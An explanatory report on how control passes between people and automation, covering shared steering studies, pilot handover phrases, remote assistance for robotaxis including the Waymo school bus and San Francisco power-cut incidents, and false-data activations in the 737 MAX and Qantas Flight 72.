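In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both push on the same wheel or stick. The person can feel what the machine is trying to do and can usually overrule it by pushing harder. Whether this helps depends on whether the two agree.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 drivers in a simulator. The car kept a constant 50 km/h while drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In some trials the driver and the automation steered together, while in others the automation stopped steering completely as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force, an arrangement called traded control. In every automated trial, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

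The more the two steering forces conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Drivers also felt less in control when the wheel resisted them, and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted to go. George and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence because their participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community. The researchers also deliberately chose simple versions of both systems. Still, the result points to a difficulty with sharing control during a fault. If the machine is wrong, the person taking over has to overcome its steering force, so that force should fade quickly when the person pushes back.

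Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, studied shared control as a way of handing over. In a simulator test with 32 drivers, it improved safety overall, especially when the reason for the handover was unrelated to the driving situation. When another vehicle braked suddenly, it increased the differences between drivers, mainly because some of them found sharing control mentally demanding. In an emergency, a driver may have no attention left to work out what the wheel is doing. Zhou and colleagues suggest training drivers to use shared control.

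### Measuring the jolt

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tried to measure how smooth a handover is. Fifteen people, including one airline pilot, watched an autopilot fly a simulated aircraft until a severe fault made it harder to control. A sound then signaled them to take over. The researchers calculated a bump score, which is the typical tracking error in the 10 seconds after the fault minus the error in the 10 seconds before it. A lower score means a smoother transfer.

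| Alert | Time after the fault | Average reaction time | Bump score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 s | 0.98 s | 82 |
| Based on the autopilot's remaining capacity | 1.1 s | 0.99 s | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 1.07 s | 216 |

Participants always reacted in about a second, yet the highest score was eight times the lowest.

However, the score is less reliable than it looks, because scoring starts at the fault rather than the takeover. With the late alert, the autopilot was still flying for about 6.6 of the 10 seconds scored, so a large part of the 216 score may be the autopilot's error rather than a jolt. In a second experiment, with a milder fault and only three participants, all three alerts scored about 200. With the late alert, the takeover came 11 seconds after the fault, when scoring had already ended. A better measure would start when control passes and record how far the machine's movement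 departs from what the person wanted.

### "You have control"

Two pilots sharing an aircraft hand over control with a spoken exchange. The pilot giving up control says "You have control", the other takes the controls and answers "I have control", and the first repeats "You have control" to confirm having let go. The first pilot keeps flying until the other answers, so someone is always at the controls. In an emergency, a pilot can shorten the exchange by announcing "I have control" and taking over.

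Both pilots may act at once without an exchange like this, as when a co-pilot on Air France 447 silently took back control. The A330's two sidesticks do not move together, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. The computers add both pilots' inputs together unless one pilot presses a priority button. If one pilot pulls halfway back and the other pushes halfway forward, the inputs cancel out, much like those of the robot and the person steering round opposite sides of the tree.

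The other possibility is that nobody acts. In George and colleagues' traded control, the automation stayed off until the driver's steering force had been below the threshold for more than a second, and then regained its authority gradually. A driver who relaxed, believing the car would steer, could therefore travel about 14 m at 50 km/h with nobody steering. The threshold was only 0.2 N·m, about the weight of a small apple on the rim of a wheel with a 20 cm radius, so a driver's knee could switch the automation off by accident. The simulated car gave no audible warning.

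A robot could copy the pilots' exchange. It would offer control and keep steering until the operator accepted with a deliberate action, such as holding down a button while lining up the stick. The robot would then give up control and confirm this on the screen and with a vibration in the stick. If nobody accepted, it would still have control and could go to its safe state. Under a related rule in Banik and Hovakimyan's method, once a person has control, the software gets it back only if both agree. An emergency stop should skip the exchange, since a person who sees the robot about to hit someone can't wait for a confirmation.

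### Sudden, staged and shared transfers

These methods give designers three broad choices.

| Transfer | How control passes | Where it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | All at once | The machine's own commands are dangerous | A jump if the controls do not match |
| Staged | In steps, such as stop, align, accept and engage | The machine can wait safely | The steps take too long |
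| Shared | Both steer while the person's share grows | The machine is moving but still working properly | Conflicting commands |

When a machine is causing the danger, it is better to cut off its automatic control at once and accept a jolt than to fade it out gradually. If a faulty sensor makes a drone bank towards a building, a four-second fade would leave three-quarters of the wrong command in force after the first second. Designers can reduce the jolt by keeping the stick aligned throughout the flight, since nobody will have time to align it during the emergency.

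The bolting robot's staged transfer suits machines that can stand still very well, because the operator gets matched controls and can look around before anything moves. Some moving machines can also use stages by handing over one function at a time. A car might keep control of its speed while the driver takes over the steering, although the handover would then have to make clear which of them was responsible for braking.

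Sharing control is most useful between these extremes, for example when a car nears the end of the motorway and its automation is working normally. The driver can get used to the steering while the car still corrects small mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' results apply better to this situation than to an emergency.

Blending hides who is responsible when people can see only the combined result. Suppose a driver steers 10 degrees right to avoid an obstacle while the software steers 6 degrees left, each with half the authority. The car turns 2 degrees right and hits the obstacle. An investigator who sees only that movement might conclude that the driver steered too weakly, when the driver responded correctly and the software cancelled most of the response. A recorder should therefore store both commands and the value of α, as well as the final movement.

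The driver also needs to know this at the time. George and colleagues cite research finding that people feel less responsible for what a machine does as its automation increases, even when they are still legally accountable. Someone who can't feel the software's contribution may not realise that it is working against them. The bolting robot avoids this confusion because either the software or the operator has full control during a step. But, as Pagliara and colleagues acknowledge, this means the operator can't nudge the tool into line while the software continues the work.

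### Making authority visible

People can agree aloud on who has control, but they may forget, and anyone who arrives later will have missed the exchange. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, propose displaying this information in the workspace itself, for example through a headset that overlays it on the real scene. The display would show who is operating, which robot or part of the task that person controls, which actions await approval, and how others can intervene.

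One example is a robot that supports a patient's leg while a nurse changes a dressing. Doctors, trainees and relatives may be talking in the same room, and the robot has to distinguish an order from a teaching remark. The display could show that the nurse has control. In another example, an experienced worker lends a trainee control of one step while keeping the right to interrupt. This second example is useful because people often hand over only part of their authority, and a light labelled only "manual" would not show who can still stop the robot.

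The proposal relies on scenarios and sets out research questions, so it is not yet evidence that such displays prevent mistakes. Grubert and colleagues accept that an ordinary screen can also show control modes. They expect a headset to help most when people move around or need to watch their work, because wearers would not have to keep turning to a separate screen.

Whichever display a designer chooses should take its information from the part of the system that selects the motor commands. If it shows "manual" as soon as the operator presses a button, it may be wrong for a second or two while the robot is still steering. An operator who trusts it could push the stick further to get a response, and the robot would then receive far too large a command when control passes.

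## Handing control to an operator far away

An operator in another city has to rely on what the robot transmits and may never have seen the street or building it is in, whereas a nurse standing beside a robot can hear its motors and see which way it is moving. One remote operator can also look after many robots. This works well unless too many of them need help at once.

### What distance adds

If a camera picture takes 150 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and a steering command takes another 150 to return, a car travelling at 30 mph covers 4 m in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 2 mph, it covers only 27 cm. Better brakes would not shorten these distances, as with the robot that had to stop before a hole.

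The delay also makes steering harder. A driver who turns the wheel and sees nothing happen tends to turn it further, then has to correct when the picture catches up. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies that run self-driving vehicles, cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delays can also be much longer than usual. May Mobility gave its usual one-way delay as 100 to 140 milliseconds and its worst case as 500.

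Cameras also may not show a low post beside the rear wheel or how steep a grassy bank is. A driver in the seat feels a tyre start to climb a kerb, but a remote driver sees at most a slight tilt in the picture.

The link can also fail completely, or an attacker can interfere with it. The machine then has to reach a safe state (for a car, the minimal risk condition) on its own, possibly just when it has asked the operator for help.

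### What rescue robots taught

Operators of rescue and military robots had these problems long before driverless taxis existed. In 2005, Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy combined ten studies of 15 ground robot models. The robots ran for only about 6 to 20 hours between failures. Common causes included short radio range and too little bandwidth for the video that operators relied on.

Murphy, who took robots into the World Trade Center rubble in 2001, later worked with Jennifer Burke on how many people a rescue robot needs. Their rule was one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, such as a camera, and one more to oversee safety. A robot with one camera needs three people under this rule, largely because someone steering through a camera has little attention left to study what it shows.

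The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015 tested human–robot teams in a mock disaster site. DARPA, the American defence research agency, degraded the radio link while the robots were indoors, so operators could not steer them continuously. Many robots fell, and only one, Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, got up by itself. Christopher Atkeson of Carnegie Mellon and members of other teams later analysed what had gone wrong. They considered operator errors the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance, and thought that better interaction between operator and robot would be the cheapest improvement.

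Radios, cameras and balancing software have all improved since these findings, and the humanoids described earlier can train for falls. But operators still find it hard to act correctly through a camera, as driverless taxis show.

### Advice or control

In remote assistance, a distant person answers a question or suggests a course while the machine keeps driving itself. Only remote driving fully transfers control, because the person directly controls the machine's motion.

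Delay matters more when a remote operator is steering than when they are answering a question. An operator telling a stationary car whether a road is closed needs several seconds to look and reply, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. When the operator is steering, that tenth of a second adds to the delay of every correction.

All seven companies in the Senate inquiry use remote assistance, but only Tesla reported letting staff drive its vehicles remotely on public roads. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its staff offer information much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. It said that a lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answered. Motional's cars can stop and propose a plan, which a remote agent approves or replaces with another, such as two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. The car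 then checks whether the manoeuvre is safe.

When a remote operator advises the machine instead of steering it, the machine remains responsible for avoiding collisions and can keep working through a short break in the link. But the advice can still determine what the machine does next. For example, a waiting car may move because an operator wrongly told it that the road was clear.

### Waymo's remote staff

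Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest work in the Philippines, according to Waymo's letter to Markey of 17 February 2026. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad.

When a car sends a request, the software gives it to an available agent with the right certification, who answers and returns to the pool. The agents do not watch particular cars. Requests range from simple ones, such as checking whether a car is clean or still occupied, to harder ones, such as suggesting a path round an obstacle. A more experienced American team deals with collisions, police and towing. Waymo says that agents usually answer within seconds, and that the car resolves most questions before the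 agent replies.

This arrangement avoids the problem Bainbridge described, in which people watching a display where little happens gradually stop noticing anything on it. But an agent starts each request without having followed the journey, so the question and pictures the car sends have to supply everything relevant, including what happened a few seconds earlier.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at fixed angles. As of February 2026, the company had used this tool only in training. If a car loses its connection, it is designed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

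Handing control to a remote operator can work well after an accident. In a collision with a student pedestrian that the NTSB is investigating, the car braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the student walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The Cruise car in San Francisco, by contrast, started moving again before anyone had looked underneath it.

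### The stopped school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

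Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus illegally. But the car had been responding correctly until the remote operator's answer to its query led it to pass the bus.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* takes the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, though a car can reject some kinds of advice more easily than others. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's own sensors can show that the path is blocked. But when the car requests help because it can't identify what is in front of it, it may have no independent basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

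The Senate report also raises the question of whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account does not describe what the agent could see.

A safer car would weigh the agent's reply against its own estimate. Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. A "No" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, which leaves about a 16 per cent chance that the signals are active, far too high for the car to pass when children may be getting on or off. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the chance to about 0.4 per cent, but only if the two agents made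 their mistakes independently. If both looked at the same blurred picture, the second answer would add much less.

Such checks take time, so they make sense only for some questions. Asking twice about a school bus delays one car by a few seconds, but doing so for every unusual parked van would double the work for the same agents.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff can also advise a car, change its destination or move it a short distance. As a last resort, they may drive it. Tesla's letter to Markey, dated 26 March 2026, says the staff can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. Elsewhere it says direct control starts only from a standstill. The software checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting commands.

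In principle, this is a sensible staged transfer. The car is stationary or nearly stationary, which gives the remote driver time to look around, and the speed cap limits the damage a crash could do. Tesla wants the option so that a badly placed car doesn't have to wait for someone to reach it in person.

By October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes all five, based on reporting by the car website Electrek. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) adds the speed of the Houston crash.

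| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A rubbish skip | 1 mph |

In the first crash, the safety monitor in the car had asked for help because the car would not move forward. In the second, the monitor had asked for help with navigation. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In Houston, the remote operator was trying to get the car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit the stump.

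Signal delay is unlikely to explain the slowest crashes. At 0.4 mph, a car moves about 5 cm in 300 milliseconds. The Dallas car was squeezing between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV, and the car in the August crash in Austin was passing between a utility pole and the skip. Misjudged clearance seems more likely in both cases, though the published descriptions do not establish it. Delay could have mattered more at 9 mph, when a car would travel 1.2 m in the same 300 milliseconds. Tesla did not give the Senate inquiry a figure for its delay.

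Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because companies file these reports only after crashes. Tesla has not published how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can work out how often a takeover ends in a crash. Five crashes would be one in 100 if there were 500 takeovers, but one in 10,000 if there were 50,000.

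Even if the crash rate were known, a fair comparison would need local drivers in the same situations. Remote operators take over cars that are already stuck, often in tight spaces, so they are likely to hit more things per mile than someone driving down an open street. The five crashes show that a low speed limit makes mistakes less harmful but doesn't prevent them. They also show that a person is not necessarily a better driver than the automated system they take over from, at least when the person sees only what the cameras show.

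### How many machines one person can serve

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles need remote help. Waymo also withheld its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, although its published totals suggest roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Motional reported that problems with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent, but its agents may be no less busy, because these figures are shares of interactions rather than totals.

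If all 3,000 Waymo cars were running, 70 agents could give each one an average of at most 1.4 minutes of attention per hour. This is strong evidence against the idea that people secretly drive Waymo's cars remotely. Human Progress, a website that makes the same argument, says Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

A simple formula gives the number of staff a fleet keeps busy:

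busy staff = vehicles × requests per vehicle per second × seconds per request.

Suppose a company has 3,000 vehicles and 70 staff. On an ordinary day, each vehicle makes one 30-second request an hour, which keeps an average of 25 staff busy (3,000 × 30 / 3,600). If the vehicles make requests independently, the number of busy staff will usually stay within about 10 of that average, so 70 staff seem more than enough.

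Suppose an event across the whole area makes each vehicle send a request every five minutes, and each request takes 60 seconds to answer. The company would need 3,000 × (1/300) × 60, or 600, staff. The 70 people on duty can answer only 70 requests a minute. Once the queue has built up, each vehicle waits about 38 minutes for a one-minute answer, drives for four minutes and joins the queue again.

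Even if the problem affects only 800 cars and the others behave normally, the company still needs about 178 staff. An average from quiet days is of little use for estimating this number, because using it means assuming that one car's trouble is unrelated to another's. A power cut, a flood or a software error gives many cars the same trouble at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark junction as one where every driver must stop and take turns. They could do this without help, but sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals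 that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area and that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes the stoppages as lasting two minutes or more. Some accounts, including that of the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they appear to have counted stoppages as vehicles.

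At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director testified that the cars had managed well early in the power cut. As more cars sent confirmation requests in the evening, replies slowed and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. Waymo named the volume of remote requests as the main cause of the stoppages. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

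A competing explanation is that some cars couldn't reach an agent at all, because the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Both explanations fit the way things got worse over several hours, since a phone mast on backup batteries can fail long after the mains. Cars were also blocking other cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noted that clearing such a jam might require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

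The queue is still the best-supported main cause, because Waymo, which has the request records, says so and the admission reflects poorly on its planning. It is less certain how many of the 1,593 stoppages the queue caused. Waymo noted in a filing to California's regulator that, without reviewing each stoppage, nobody can always be sure the car needed the help it received. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the regulator that the city's records could not give a complete picture either.

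The mass stop of driverless taxis in Wuhan in 2026 needs the same caution. Many stopped cars are not by themselves evidence of a queue for human help, because a fault in shared software or in the network can stop a whole fleet while its remote staff sit idle. Records of requests and replies would help distinguish the two, since in a queue, requests pile up and waiting times lengthen before most of the cars stop, while in a shared fault the cars stop first or their requests never arrive. Without such records, Wuhan should not be counted as another case like San Francisco.

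### Keeping one queue from stopping a fleet

Staffing for the worst hour would be expensive. In the invented example, about 575 of the 600 staff would have nothing to do at any moment on an ordinary day, and they would have little practice when the emergency came. Companies can do more by changing what happens when the queue grows.

One remedy is to answer a shared question once. If 800 cars request help with dark traffic lights, an agent can send them all word that the power is out. Waymo's main fix works roughly like this, giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but not with a shared problem that nobody has anticipated.

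A car can also stop waiting for the operator and decide for itself. The Electric Elves' software could take a decision back from a person who had not answered in time, and a car at a dark junction could do the same after, say, 20 seconds. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that this would often be safe. But the time limit has to depend on the question. A car that is unsure about a school bus should wait as long as the bus is there.

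A company can also reduce the number of cars in service. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or pass work to another centre. Waymo eventually suspended its San Francisco service, but it did not cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and those cars kept sending requests to remote staff. A company could decide beforehand to stop accepting new trips in an area once the average wait for remote help there passes, say, 30 seconds.

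Operators should also help a car blocking a fire engine before one waiting in an empty side street, and Waymo told the city that it had introduced a form of triage. Triage depends on knowing which car is in the way, and people on the street are the most likely to know. On the night of the power cut, the city made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA reports that a Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

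The first queue had caused a second one on the hotline. From July 2026, California required companies to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds. A quick answer is only useful if that person can move the car, and San Francisco's fire department says that remote staff sometimes can't. During the power cut, Waymo's roadside teams and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles, and emergency workers moved two more.

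## When a protective function acts on false data or hostile commands

A protective function with a faulty sensor may not detect the fault and may act immediately, overriding a person who can see that there is no danger. Sidney Dekker and David Woods call this "wrong, strong, and silent" automation in a 2024 paper of that name in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The machine's action would be correct if its data were accurate, but the real situation is different. The machine also has more authority than the person and gives little sign of what it is doing. The Cruise car in San Francisco similarly treated a frontal impact as a side impact and pulled over.

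### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Dekker and Woods base their argument on two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. If the angle of attack seemed too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots control the nose mainly with the elevators, hinged panels along the back of the stabilizer. They can also trim the aircraft, which means tilting the stabilizer itself, using electric switches.

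MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this among nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators identified in the first crash, on 29 October 2018. The aircraft's left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and it shook for most of the flight. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes.

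Two minutes later the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS tilted the stabilizer for about ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the trim scale. A pilot then trimmed the other way for five seconds, bringing it back to 4.7. Three more such cycles would have left the trim at 0.5 units. The effect of MCAS could accumulate because the stabilizer stays where the last command leaves it, whereas the elevators return when the pilot releases the column. As the stabilizer tilts further, the pilot has to pull harder on the column, until the elevators can no longer compensate.

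The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS for several minutes. Fortune (2018) reported that the trim moved more than 30 times, and that trimming against MCAS stopped it only temporarily. In the last 30 seconds or so, the pilots countered it less strongly and the aircraft dived. Creedy (2019) reported in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that the safety assessment assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The tests behind it covered neither the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement nor repeated activation.

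The pilots had no clear indication that MCAS was acting. The trim wheels beside them turn whenever the stabilizer moves, including during normal automatic trimming, so the movement did not identify MCAS as the cause. The flight manual and training did not mention MCAS, and an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was not available on this aircraft.

The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew stopped MCAS with two cut-out switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and landed safely in Jakarta. Their fault report mentioned neither the switches nor the shaking column, so the next crew did not learn about the remedy.

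### Why the cut-out failed in the second crash

After the first crash, Boeing told airlines that pilots should trim against MCAS and, if necessary, use the cut-out switches and then move the stabilizer by hand with the trim wheel. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the switches, but the aircraft still crashed.

The left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after take-off. After MCAS activated twice, the crew switched off the electric trim, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. This stopped MCAS, but the pilots had not fully reversed its effect and could now do so only with the trim wheel. According to the summary of the cockpit recording in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, both pilots strained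 at the wheel and remarked that it was not working.

The engines were still at take-off thrust, so the aircraft was flying very fast. The force of the air on a surface grows roughly with the square of speed. If turning the wheel takes 100 newtons at 200 knots, it takes about 290 at 340 knots. Pulling back on the column can add to this load, because the raised elevators also press on the stabilizer. The pilots were pulling back to keep the nose up, and this made the wheel harder to turn.

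According to The Independent, the pilots finally switched the electric trim back on. This let MCAS move the stabilizer, and it pushed the nose down again. The cut-out had disconnected both the faulty function and the electric trim, which was the pilots' best means of correcting its effects, so they could not restore one without the other.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that the Ethiopian investigation blamed only Boeing. The NTSB argued that a crew following the procedure would have used the electric trim to reduce the forces on the column, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months earlier. France's BEA (2023) agreed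 with the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before it activated.

The NTSB's criticism is plausible, since the Lion Air crew in Indonesia had shown that the cut-out could work. But it also applies to the override, which worked only if pilots first trimmed the aircraft and controlled its speed, while the column shook and several alarms distracted them. A crew might well use the cut-out first, because it stops the movement they are fighting.

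### False readings on Qantas Flight 72

Using more than one sensor would have made the MAX much safer, but it doesn't always prevent false activation. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 twice pitched down by itself. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, and two of them were giving correct readings.

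Each sensor sent its readings through a separate data unit. Normally, a computer can take the median of three readings, so that one wrong value has no effect. Airbus did not do this for angle of attack because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. The software instead worked as follows:

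1. It averaged the readings from units 1 and 2.
2. If either reading jumped too far from the median of all three, the software ignored both for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value.
3. If a unit's reading stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the software rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, it accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without making the comparison in step 2.

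This handled almost every kind of error. But unit 1 produced a brief false reading, then another that was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. The first was too short for the software to reject the unit, and the software used the second without checking it. The real angle was about 2.3 degrees and the false reading was 50.6, so the software calculated an average of about 26 degrees. Two functions designed to prevent dangerously high angles then moved the elevators down by a total of 10 degrees.

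The captain pulled back immediately, but his stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft dropped 690 feet in 23 seconds before he returned it to its original altitude. Many people hit the ceiling, and 119 of the 315 on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

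The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air-data part of unit 1. They had two minutes, but no message identified that part as faulty. They received stall and overspeed warnings and many other messages, none of which indicated a problem with the flight controls. After the accident, Airbus gave pilots a procedure for this fault. When the fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air-data part in 28 seconds and nothing worse followed.

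The design also limited the harm on Flight 72. The two functions could not have moved the elevators much further than they did, and they released the elevators as soon as the false value had passed. Near the ground, one function was inactive and the other acted only after two seconds of high readings, by which time the software would have rejected a single faulty unit. The flight control computers detected inconsistencies after each pitch-down and eventually switched to a control law with less protection. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that this fault could have destroyed the aircraft.

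| | 737 MAX | Qantas 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack data | One sensor | Average of two, usually checked against a third |
| What moved | The stabilizer, which stayed where it was put | The elevators, which returned |
| Pilots' control | Needed more and more force | No effect for 1.8 and 2.8 seconds |
| Result | Two crashes, 346 deaths | 119 injuries, no deaths |

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* gives MCAS as an example of excessive automation. The comparison with Qantas 72 suggests that the amount of automation was not the main problem. The A330's computers had far more control over the aircraft in normal flight than MCAS did, but their error was brief and had a fixed maximum size.

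### Hard and soft limits

A pilot cannot exceed a hard limit, however far they move the stick. The A330 has hard limits when its full envelope protection is working. A soft limit resists the pilot but yields to enough force. On Boeing's 777, for example, the control column becomes heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit. Auto GCAS, the F-16's collision avoidance system, also yields to the pilot, who can interrupt it.

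The best argument for hard limits is that a person in an emergency can demand the machine's maximum safe performance without having to judge where the limit is. When an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the captain pulled his stick fully back just before touchdown. American investigators found that the protection let him do this without risking a stall. But they also found that the software weakened his last commands to raise the nose, a drawback even in this favourable case.

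Supporters of soft limits argue that exceeding a limit is sometimes better than crashing. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after one engine lost power. The pilots pulled out at around 5 g, twice the load the aircraft was designed to withstand in normal service. The load permanently bent the wings and tore pieces off the tail, but everyone survived. A hard limit on load might have made the recovery too slow, but envelope protection might also have kept the aircraft from rolling over in the first place.

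Neither type is always better. Let p be the share of activations that come from false data, and q the chance that a person wrongly pushes through a soft limit when the danger is real. If both mistakes do equal harm, a hard limit is better when

p < (1 − p) × q.

If false data causes 1 per cent of activations and q is 5 per cent, a hard limit leads to harm in 1 of every 100 activations and a soft limit in about 5. If false data causes half of the activations, the hard limit leads to harm in 50 of every 100 and the soft limit in 2 or 3. These figures assume that people always manage to push through a soft limit when they should. The Ethiopian crew could not overcome the forces from MCAS.

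A protective function's activations are more likely to be false when the danger is rare. If an aircraft approaches a dangerous angle once in ten million flights, and a sensor fault falsely indicates one once in a million, ten of every eleven activations are false. A hard limit against a very rare event is therefore justified only if the data behind it is extremely reliable. By contrast, a robot's cliff sensor detects real stairs every day, so most of its activations are probably correct.

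### What a protective function needs

A protective function first needs independent sensors. With two sensors, a robot can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is wrong, so it needs a third to take a majority vote. The vote works only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. Two would then fail in the same hour by coincidence about once in ten billion hours. But if 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause, such as ice, both fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Sensors of different kinds, such as a camera and a laser scanner, are less likely to share a cause of failure.

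Software should also check whether a reading is physically possible. The ATSB lists designs that might have prevented the Qantas accident, including a limit on how fast each reading may change and a comparison between angle of attack and pitch. A large aircraft's angle of attack cannot go from 2 to 50 degrees in a fraction of a second during steady cruise. But each additional check can introduce new errors. The flaw in the A330's software came from a redesign Airbus made to fix a problem it had found in flight testing.

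A protective function should also have a limit on its total effect. A limit of 2.5 degrees per activation gives little protection if the function can activate repeatedly. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and always leaves the pilots enough elevator control to overcome it. A similar rule for a robot arm might let its software push the operator's hand away from an obstacle once, then require a new reading from a second sensor before it pushes again. A function that stops the robot can have wider authority where stopping is safe, as it usually is for a warehouse robot but not for a drone in flight.

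People also need to see that the function is active and which reading triggered it. A message such as "Front laser reports an obstacle at 1 m, braking" would let an operator check the reading against the camera picture.

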